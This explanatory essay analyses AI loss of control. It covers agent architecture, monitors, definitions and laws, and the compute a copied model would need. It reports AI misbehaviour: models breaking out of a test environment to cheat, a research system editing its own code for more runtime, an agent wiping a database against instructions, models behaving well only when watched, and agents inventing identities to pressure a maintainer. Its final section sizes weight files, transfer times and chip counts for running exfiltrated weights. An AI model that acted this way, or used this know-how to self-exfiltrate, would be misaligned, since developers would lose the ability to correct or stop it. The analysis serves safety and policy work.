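# Can a misaligned AI escape human control without leaving its data centre?

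## The parts of a running AI system and where each one sits

Loss of control over an AI system means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. Films, news stories and much technical writing depict this as the system copying itself out of its developer's data centre, a building full of networked computers, to a machine the developer cannot reach. Whether a system would have to leave the data centre to escape human control depends partly on what its parts are and where they are. A system has only a few parts, and they are rarely in the same place.

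A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. The term implies neither malice nor consciousness, so the question of whether people can stop such a system does not depend on whether it has a mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, defines alignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. Its glossary includes two ordinary ways this can fail: developers may specify an objective that only approximates what they wanted, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training data but carries over badly to new situations. Such failures can lead a system to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), cheating was a primary driver when the company's models broke out of their test environment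 in July 2026 while looking for solutions to their test tasks online.

### Weights and inference

The central part of the system is the model, which consists of a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. After training ends, the weights stay the same until the developer trains a new version. The file can be stored on a disk indefinitely and does nothing while it is only stored.

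To get output, someone has to load the weights onto chips and run them, which is called inference. Software first converts the incoming text into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The chips use the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Each token takes one pass through the same weights (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). The host is the hardware that runs the model, together with whoever operates it. For most leading commercial models, the host is the developer or a cloud company working with it. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the host can be anyone with enough chips.

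The model itself keeps no record from one request to the next. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes it in a guide for builders as a "stateless inference service", meaning that each request must include everything the model needs to answer it. Other software must therefore store information between requests and carry out any actions, since inference produces only tokens.

### One action of a coding agent, step by step

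The agent program, also known as a scaffold or harness, is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and arranges for its actions to be carried out. Together, the model and the agent program make an AI agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human involvement. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin of OpenAI describes the agent program behind Codex, the company's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a single action from start to finish.

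Suppose a programmer asks the agent to find out why a piece of software fails one of its tests. The agent program first puts together a long text. It contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may use (such as running a command or searching the web), a description of which folders the agent may change and whether it may use the network, the name of its working folder, and finally the programmer's request. The program sends this text over the internet to an inference server, a computer that has the weights loaded and answers requests.

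The inference server runs the weights on the text and sends back a reply. The reply may be a finished answer for the programmer, but early in a task it is more often a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. At this point the command is only text, and it has no effect unless another piece of software carries it out.

The agent program now reads the reply and works out what the model has requested. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, regard this as the natural place for a safety check. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes how the agent program can send the proposed command to a weaker but more trusted model to be checked. Depending on the result, the program runs the command, flags it for a person to review, or discards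 it and picks another action. Much of oversight, meaning the ways people see what an AI does, correct it and stop it, can take place at this step.

If the command passes, the agent program sends it to a sandbox, an isolated computer with limited access to anything else. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud, which limit the code a model can run and the effects its actions can have beyond the sandbox. The sandbox runs the command and returns a list of the files. The agent program adds the list to the end of the text it started with and sends all of it, including the instructions, to the inference server again.

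The server can reuse most of its earlier computation when the whole conversation is resent, because the new text always begins with an exact copy of the old text. Bolin concedes that resending everything looks wasteful, but it makes each request complete in itself, so the inference service does not need to store the conversation. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model sends the programmer an ordinary message, which ends the turn.

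A long task eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request. Codex then replaces the accumulated conversation with a shorter version. Other agent programs let the model write notes to files and read them back in a later session. An agent's apparent memory is mostly stored text, and the agent program controls when the model receives it.

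### Why the parts run on separate machines

Redwood Research's post clarifies the common phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on", which could usually refer to any of at least three machines: the inference server, the server that runs the agent program, and the machine that executes the commands. Redwood expects these to be logically separate computers almost always, and probably physically separate ones, even at a fairly careless company, because the jobs call for different equipment.

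| Part | Its job | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Holds the weights and turns text into replies | A data centre with specialised AI chips, shared by many users |
| Agent program | Assembles the text, reads replies, passes on commands | An ordinary server at the developer, or the user's own computer |
| Logs and stored notes | Record the task so far | Storage at the developer or the user |
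| Sandbox | Carries out commands and holds the files under work | A disposable cloud machine, a customer's network or a laptop |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted this layout after problems with an earlier one. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how its engineers first put the agent program, the session log and the sandbox into a single container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a small computer. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers struggled to diagnose problems because inspecting the container often meant seeing a customer's data. The code that Claude wrote also ran in the same container as passwords and access keys, so an outsider who planted misleading instructions where Claude would read them might get it to reveal those credentials. Anthropic then separated the three parts so that each could fail or be replaced alone, and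 moved the keys to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. The typical wait for the first token of a reply also fell by roughly 60%. Anthropic made the change for reasons of cost, reliability and protection against outsiders, which will still apply whatever a company thinks about misaligned AI.

The sandbox does not have to belong to the developer. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes an arrangement in which OpenAI runs the agent program while the commands run in a remote sandbox, on the customer's laptop or elsewhere on the customer's infrastructure. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a similar option, in which customers keep the sandbox inside their own private cloud so that the agent's files and network traffic never leave it. A single action by an agent may therefore begin in an office, pass through a data centre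 in another country and take effect back in the office within a few seconds.

These places also have different protections. The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an inference server needs to do little except answer requests. Redwood points out that it does not need permission to open outgoing connections. A sandbox is meant to run unvetted code, and for many tasks its operators deliberately give it internet access. Escaping a sandbox is therefore different from copying the weights. An agent that escapes can run commands on machines where its operators did not want them run, which may do serious damage. But its next command still has to come from the inference server, where the weights remain. To copy the weights, the agent would have to reach a machine that holds them and move a very large file off it.

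Redwood gives the example of an agent running on an employee's own laptop. Inference runs in Anthropic's data centre, next to the weights, but the agent's commands run on the laptop, which has no access to that data centre. If the agent tried to break in and steal the weights, it would have no advantage over any other hacker on the internet.

This separation is an engineering convention, and it has exceptions. Redwood's author runs a personal agent with the agent program and its commands on the same laptop. The Japanese company Sakana AI did the same with an automated research system, which then edited its own code to give itself more time to run. Some AI research also requires putting model weights on the machine where the agent works, so the sandbox and the weights are in the same place. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, all the parts may be on one computer. Redwood's three-way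 split is normal for the leading commercial models, whose weights are secret.

### Why "the AI" has no single location

Talking about a single inference server is a simplification, because a popular model runs on many. Beckmann and Butlin describe several complications. The same model talks with many users at once, on chips in data centres far apart. One conversation often occupies several chips, and one chip can handle several conversations in parallel. Successive messages in a conversation may go to different servers, for example in New York, then Texas, then California. Some services also switch from one model to another partway through a conversation.

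An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one conversation or task. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, and none is tied to a particular chip. An instance begins when an agent program sends its first request and lasts only as long as the task, but its records can last longer. In Anthropic's design, the session log is stored outside the agent program, so if the program crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last entry. The new program may run on another server and send its requests to other chips, and the user may not notice.

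Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, holds an instance together. Beckmann and Butlin report Jonathan Birch's view that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that the chips also keep intermediate results from earlier tokens and draw on them heavily. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model much smaller than today's leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. These results hardly tie an instance to a place, because any machine with the same weights can work them out again from the text, though this takes some time. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

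Few users have reason to think about the separate parts of an AI system. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, observes that telling apart the model, its execution, the conversation and the supporting software takes more understanding than most chatbot users plausibly have. They encounter one name and one way of speaking, so it is natural for them to assume that one thing in one place is behind both.

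### The AI in a box

The idea of an AI that sits in one place and might get out is older than this machinery. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, responded to people who proposed keeping an advanced AI in "sealed hardware" with a single text channel to its programmers. He thought a mind far beyond human level would talk its way out, and he offered to demonstrate by playing the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, with a doubter as gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper refused to let him out, Yudkowsky would pay. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. Yudkowsky refused to say how he had persuaded them, and called the results strictly anecdotal evidence.

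Under the rules Yudkowsky drew up after the second game, the AI won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to release it. Accepting a complex blueprint from the AI or giving it a limited internet connection did not count, although Yudkowsky granted that a real AI could obviously use such things to escape. He excluded these routes because he was testing whether a person could resist persuasion.

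Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes "boxing" among several methods for controlling a very capable AI. A table in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes boxing as physical or informational containment that limits the system's sensors and actuators, the devices through which it perceives and acts. For physical boxing, the philosopher John Danaher's account of the book for IEET, a technology ethics institute, describes an AI in a container without robotic arms or anything else it could use to break out. The container might also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because the AI might generate them by moving electrons around in its own processors.

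All this assumes that the AI is in the same place as its computer and begins to affect the world only when it escapes. That was a reasonable assumption before anyone had built such a machine. Today, putting a Faraday cage around an inference server but leaving its network cable connected would make no difference to a coding agent working in a customer's network. The server would still send replies over the cable, and an agent program at the other end would turn them into commands, often hundreds of times in a task and mostly with nobody reading them first.

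## What control consists of and what counts as escape

A programmer controls a coding agent without confining it, by giving it a task, checking its work, correcting its mistakes, stopping it if correction fails, and restoring any files it has damaged. The model's developer does similar things on a larger scale, by training the model, keeping logs, issuing updates and, if necessary, refusing to run it. People repeat these steps, and control can fail at any of them. If some steps fail only after an AI has moved to another machine, a misaligned AI has to move to defeat them. If every step can fail while the AI stays where it is, keeping it inside the data centre protects people less than it seems to.

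### Control as a loop

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and then to achieve them reliably, or the "setting and getting of goals" for short. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, although nearly everyone wants it and gets it every day, because it would happen anyway. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating is not in control either, because the method would not reliably work again.

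On this account, people need four things to be in control. First, they must be able to set goals, and to change them when they turn out badly. Second, they need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year goes through this cycle too slowly to keep a room warm. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Even a good thermostat can't keep a room warm in a blizzard if the heater is too weak. Fourth, the goals of everyone and everything they rely on, from truck drivers to AI agents, have to fit well enough with their own.

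Whether people are in control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, f(g, s), which is "yes" if system s can reliably achieve goal g and "no" if it cannot. For example, a developer might fully control whether its weights stay on its own servers but have little control over whether the agents running from those weights follow instructions.

Watson and Brezovec, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, never command it. The reply is that someone who watches how the system responds, and steps in so that it usually ends up where they want it, has imperfect but useful control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep, and a company running thousands of instances of a model is in much the same position.

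Safety engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) defines an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP and its hazard analysis method, STPA, to AI. In the paper's basic model, a controller (a person or team) acts on a process (whatever system contains the AI) through an actuator and learns about it through a sensor. Actuators include a change to the model's standing instructions, a retrained model, new safeguards on how customers access it, and an emergency shutdown.

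An analyst using STPA looks for four ways each of these actions could cause trouble. People may fail to take it when needed, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Shutting a system down an hour after the harm, for example, is a failure of timing. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially hard with AI, which may act much faster than the people in charge of it.

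Their analysis covers only the simplest case, in which people oversee one system that contains an AI and is already running. It leaves out groups of agents, AI that helps people supervise other AI, and the training stage. They also leave open whether the analysis would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody can draw a workable loop for such a system, that would at least be a reason not to build it.

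### Which steps fail only if the AI moves

A misaligned AI already has the wrong goals. It usually acquires them in training, on the developer's own chips, before anyone has put it to work. The developer can still reset its goals by retraining it if someone notices the problem.

A loss of control may be hard to notice even when the developer can see everything the model does. Barrett and colleagues describe a model that can tell a test from real use, behaves as intended when people are likely to catch it, and pursues other aims when they are not. The developer's logs could then be complete and still give a false impression. An AI might also manipulate the information that reaches the people watching it. It could do all of this without leaving its original machine, but moving to someone else's hardware would make it harder to observe, because the developer would have no logs of the copy running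 there.

Correction can also fail in the data centre. An AI with its own aims may follow people's instructions only when they do not interfere with those aims, and safeguards designed for a weaker model may not work on a stronger one. But while the model runs on its developer's hardware, the developer can change the instructions, the agent program or the weights, which it cannot do to a copy in a stranger's possession.

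Where a model runs matters most for the ability to stop it. A developer that runs the inference server can shut the server down, and the agent, whatever its aims, can then take no further steps decided by the model. If the weights are running elsewhere, someone has to find the new host and get its operator to stop the model.

People can fail to stop a model that has not left its data centre. They may find out too late that they need to, or they may depend on the model too much to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because revenue, essential services or their own reputations depend on it. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do in practice, using the example of a heater that could warm the room but has been set never to run at full power. Similarly, a shutdown switch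 could stop a model but will not if nobody is willing to press it. An AI could also interfere with the check on who is giving orders, so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor.

Whether harm can be undone depends little on where the AI's weights are. *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after its users had explicitly told it not to make changes. Regaining control of the agent was simple. Recovering data after such an accident depends on backups, but a backup can't heal an injury or make a published secret private again.

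So each of the five steps can fail without the AI moving. Moving mainly affects correction and stopping, and can make both impossible for the developer. Chin and colleagues point out that people can even lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence flooded the courts, judges would find it harder to reach sound verdicts, although no AI would be running the courts.

### How the published definitions differ

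Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found no agreed definition of loss of control, and the phrase's uses in other industries did not help. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that someone has lost a radioactive source.

The *International AI Safety Report* has one of the stricter definitions of loss of control. Its 2025 edition limited the term to cases where at least one general-purpose AI system is running outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Chin and colleagues list the 2026 edition among the works that still describe it as AI systems operating outside human control. Under the 2025 wording, a model that was stolen and obeyed the thieves would not count, because someone would still control it even though its developer did not.

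The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, sets a lower bar. It refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the loss need not last. As Stix and colleagues note, the wiped database therefore counts under the Code but not under the *International AI Safety Report*. A model that cheats on a test arguably counts under the Code too. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 goes further and includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults.

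The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). Its paper, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, separates losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI. Examples of the first are an AI that bypasses its safety measures, replicates itself or connects to outside networks without permission. In the second, people hand over decisions bit by bit, or find they cannot resist a system they do not fully understand.

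IST also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen worrying behaviour only in experiments; at level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern; and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large. The levels rise as the behaviour becomes more common and more harmful, and none depends on where the model runs. IST also lists seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and self-preservation. Only one of the seven, acquiring resources without authorisation, is mainly about reaching beyond set boundaries.

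Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They then graded these by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way, but it doesn't include how hard it is to repair past damage.

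One classification divides loss of control into three grades. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The line between the two is about $1.4 billion in damage, the inflation-adjusted threshold the US government set in 2011 for a cyberattack of national importance. Strict loss of control covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Four of the 12 scenarios end in strict loss of control.

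The grades are easy to use, but they don't distinguish how much damage an escape causes from how hard it is to stop. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence because they had nothing better. They argue that the two are close enough for the 12 scenarios they plotted. But their graph has no place for an event that causes little damage and is very hard to stop, such as a copied model that nobody can find and that has not yet done anything.

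### One case under four definitions

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI agent to order stock. The model runs on its developer's servers throughout, and the agent program runs in the chain's cloud account. Managers have told the agent to keep the shelves full and stay within a spending limit. One Friday evening it starts ordering far above the limit and leaves the extra orders out of the summaries that managers read. On Monday an accountant notices, and the chain cuts off the agent's access within ten minutes. By then the agent has ordered $60 million of goods. The chain cancels most of the orders and loses $20 million on the rest.

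This was a loss of control under the EU Code, since for a whole weekend nobody could reliably direct the agent. It was not one under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, because there was a clear path to regaining control and the accountant found it. Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation, because it was easy to contain and the damage was far below $1.4 billion.

IST's definition can be read in two ways. On Monday the managers could constrain the agent, but they could not reverse all its orders. This was loss of control if failing at one of the three things is enough, but not if the operator must be unable to do any of them. Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to returning the system itself to an earlier safe state, which the chain could do fairly easily.

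Now suppose the orders were fine, but the model had copied its weights from the developer's systems to a rented server abroad, where the copy is running and has so far harmed nobody. Most people would call this an escape, though they would hardly use that word for the supermarket's weekend of bad orders. It probably also counts under the EU Code, because the developer can neither modify nor shut down the copy, although the server's owner could. It counts under the *International AI Safety Report* if nobody has a clear way to find the server and switch it off, and under IST's definition if nobody can contain or delete the copy. It ranks below the weekend of bad orders on a scale measured in dollars, however, because it has not cost anything yet.

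A dollar scale doesn't capture the difference between these two cases. The running copy is worrying because of what it might do later and because the developer would be unable to intervene. The weekend of bad orders did real damage even though every part of the system was where it belonged.

### Four things that can get out

When people say an AI has got out, they may mean its weights, its agent program and notes, the effects of its actions, or the authority to make decisions. Each kind of escape has different requirements and leaves people with different ways to respond.

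| What gets out | Does it need a new host? | Can people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the copy is to run. A stored copy needs only a disk | Only through whoever operates the new host, and separately for each copy |
| Agent program and notes | No. They need an ordinary computer and can go on using the developer's model | Yes, by refusing the program's requests, unless it can switch to another model |
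| Effects of actions | No | People can prevent further actions but may be unable to reverse earlier ones |
| Decision-making authority | No | Technically yes, if they are willing to bear the cost |

Researchers call it self-exfiltration when an AI copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. Self-replication also requires the AI to set up a working copy on another machine. People can steal the weights too, which puts them equally beyond the developer's reach, whatever the model's aims. In what researchers call an internal rogue deployment, a model runs on the developer's own hardware without the developer's safety measures, so no weights need to leave the data centre.

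An agent program with its notes is much easier to move than a leading model, since it consists of ordinary code and text. Someone who found it running on an unexpected computer might reasonably say it had escaped. But if it still sent its requests to the developer's inference server, the developer could end its activity by closing the account. The program might then keep its old notes and instructions but switch to a different, open-weight model.

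An agent's actions routinely have effects outside its sandbox, such as when it sends an email or makes a payment, because an agent that could not do this would be of little use to most customers. The supermarket lost its $20 million even though neither the weights nor the agent program had moved.

Authority is the least visible of the four. An AI gains it when people hand over decisions they used to make themselves, and keeps it if they lose the staff, skills or will to take those decisions back. This can happen gradually and with everyone's consent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare it to Soviet citizens ceding property and free speech to the party, while the system they had created came to exist mainly to preserve itself. The comparison is loose, but it shows that people can lose control of something that was never confined.

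### What the laws count

Lawmakers have had to choose among these meanings. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

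- unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
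- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the first kind of incident in SB 53 concerns weights, while the other three concern behaviour or its results. The law is stricter about some harmless deception inside the data centre than about a harmless escape from it, because only the rule on deception requires no harm. If a model copied its weights to a foreign server and nobody got hurt, its developer would not have to report this under the rule on weights, though it might have to under the rule on deception. If a model deceived its monitors without leaving the developer's servers, the deception could be reportable straight away.

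The planning duties cover both. Developers with revenues above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". They must also explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must normally send the state a summary of those risks every three months.

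An earlier State Senate text of New York's bill listed several kinds of "safety incident". One was the theft, inadvertent release or "escape of the model weights". Another was defined by the model's behaviour and covered a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. Either counted even if it injured no one, provided it was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, the escape of weights was still on the list when the governor signed the act in December 2025.

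By then the governor had negotiated a replacement, which legislators introduced on January 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It no longer uses the word "escape", and instead uses "exfiltration" for weights and "evading the control" for behaviour. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, gives January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect.

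The EU Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that companies have to assess and mitigate. It defines this risk by what people can still do with a model, and does not require the weights to be moved. Barrett and colleagues quote the passage after the definition, which lists self-replication as one possible source of the risk, along with deception, resistance to having goals changed and several others.

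California and New York both include "loss of control" in their lists of incidents, but neither defines it. Regulators will have to decide what the term means if a case depends on it. What happened at the supermarket over the weekend would not settle that question, because nobody was hurt.

### The dispute over "escape" and "rogue"

The statutes mostly avoid the word "escape", but journalists and AI companies use it, and some people think they shouldn't. In *Going rogue*, a column for the business magazine *Fortune*, Ahmed (2026) complains that AI models are now said to "escape" like prisoners and to "hallucinate" where other products malfunction. Ahmed argues that this language suits the companies that make the models, because the public loses sight of human responsibility once it believes that the agents act on their own.

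In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos model engaged in harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source software project and made up online identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer caught the attempt and refused. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said these agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California calls the wider problem "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the company that deploys the system, its business client and the user can each blame one of the others.

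The worry about blame seems right, but Seth's account of the agents goes too far. People chose the task and set the limits, or failed to set them, and they are answerable for that. However, the institute said the behaviour appeared "without specific prompting", and as far as its statement shows, nobody told the agent to invent people. Engineers who took "exactly what human beings told them to do" literally would look only at the instructions and miss the model's part in the behaviour.

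There is also a case for talking about an AI's goals. Chin and colleagues treat anything that shows enough goal-directed behaviour as having goals, without first establishing that it is conscious. People already say that corporations "want" to maximise profit without supposing that corporations have feelings. The usual replacement, "malfunction", can mislead because it suggests a broken part. A central point of STAMP is that a system can become dangerous while every component works as designed, so someone looking for a broken component may find nothing wrong.

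Such language does not have to excuse the company either. Barrett and colleagues use a model in which the people who set the limits, watched the system and decided whether to intervene are as much a part of the analysis as the AI. They repeat Leveson's criticism of accident investigations that focus on the triggering event and neglect the organisation that let the controls decay. California's legislators likewise wrote of a model "evading the control" of its developer, but still put the duty to report on the developer.

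This defence works better for "goal" and "deceive" than for "escape" and "rogue". "Rogue" implies that the AI has a bad character, which explains nothing. "Escape" suggests a cage and a moment of getting out, as does the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub that may want to kill its owner when it grows up. "Escape" is at least accurate for weights that have left a building, but it is misleading for effects and authority because it draws attention to a boundary that nothing had to cross.

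The concern about responsibility also has a practical side in New York, where the act does not prevent a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. The act does not define "factor", and a company whose agent had done something nobody asked for might well argue that the agent was one. That argument would not necessarily be a good one, and the act would still require the developer to report.

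## The computing power a copied model would need

A copied model needs chips with enough memory to hold its weights, and the number of chips limits what the copy can do. Leading developers of closed models don't disclose the models' sizes, so any estimate has to start from open-weight models, whose sizes are public.

The largest of these, Kimi K3, is a good stand-in. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is titled *Kimi K3* and lists its scores alongside those of closed models from the same months. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, it scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, scoring 23.4 against their 28.6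 and 32.3.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models overall trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models*. These figures compare ability, and a closed model could still be several times larger than an open model of similar ability.

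### File size and transfer time

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers long used two bytes per parameter. At that rate, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model with 46.7 billion parameters, takes up 93.4 gigabytes (GB), according to *MELINOE* (2026), a paper on running models with little memory. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, or 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

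Kimi K3 takes up fewer bytes per parameter. The chipmaker AMD (2026) gives its file size as 1.5609 terabytes for 2.78 trillion parameters, an average of about 0.56 bytes each. Most parameters take up four bits, or half a byte. The rest of the file consists of parameters that the developer left at two bytes each and scale factors for the four-bit parameters.

Transfer time is file size divided by bandwidth. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3 would take nearly three and a half hours at that speed, 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and about two weeks at 10 megabits per second. File size is therefore a serious obstacle only where the developer keeps outgoing connections slow.

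### How many chips hold one copy

The chips read weights for every token they produce, so the weights should be in the chips' fast memory. Software can keep some of them in a server's ordinary memory instead, but the model then runs much more slowly. The chips also need working memory, mainly for the intermediate results they keep from earlier tokens. The minimum number of chips is the size of the weights plus the working memory, divided by the memory per chip and rounded up.

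A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter has 1,000 GB of weights. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so running the model takes at least eight chips. Seven would have 987 GB in total, which is too little even for the weights, while eight would have 1,128 GB, leaving 128 GB for everything else.

AMD did the same calculation for Kimi K3 on eight of its own MI355X chips, counting each part of the file separately. Each chip has about 309 GB of memory and loads 205 GB of the file. That is more than an even eighth, which would be 195 GB, because every chip needs its own copy of some parts. A single conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, adds another 15.5 GB per chip, bringing the total to just over 220 GB, or 71% of the memory. AMD then tested whether the model worked properly on this set-up by having it answer 1,319 school maths problems.

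Simple division suggests that six of these chips might be enough, but they come eight to a server. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill more than eleven H200s, so a copy running on those chips would need two eight-chip servers. The recipe in *Kimi K3* (2026), from the widely used open-source inference program vLLM, also uses two.

Kimi K3 needs a machine with enough memory for all its parameters, even though it uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 896 small networks called experts and use 16 of them for each token. This saves a great deal of computation but hardly any memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

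vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a tighter fit than AMD does. It warns that the model can "barely fit" in a DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. The two accounts are compatible, because AMD counted one long conversation and left out several overheads, whereas a commercial service has many customers at once. AMD's figures leave about 89 GB free on each chip, enough for perhaps five more conversations of a million tokens.

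Other models need less. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has a trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a reduced-precision version runs on four B200s or B300s. Four B200s have less than 0.8 terabytes of memory in total, so the weights in that version must average less than a byte each. vLLM's guide to the company's previous large model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, lists two versions for different chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter model on four older AMD accelerators. Those chips can't calculate with four-bit numbers directly and have to unpack them first, which slows them down.

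| Model | Parameters | Published set-ups that run it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 B300s, 8 MI355Xs, 16 B200s or two H200 servers |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 4 B200s or B300s, at reduced precision |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 8 H200s at one byte per parameter, or 4 B200s at four bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4 MI250s, mostly at four bits |

### One copy, thousands of instances or a successor

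Each of these set-ups can hold one copy of the weights, which can support more than one instance. AMD's test configuration handles up to 64 conversations at a time, each of up to 16,384 tokens. At that rate, a thousand instances would need 16 servers, or 128 chips. Agents on long tasks need more chips per instance. If each had a million tokens of text in its context, a server could hold about six instances, and a thousand would need about 1,300 chips.

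A single copy that is slow by commercial standards would still write a lot of text. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM's team measured 118 tokens per second for one user, or roughly 90 words. The speed rose to 370 tokens per second when a small model drafted several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single pass. A copy running on poor hardware at a tenth of the 118-token speed would still write a million tokens a day, or around 750,000 words.

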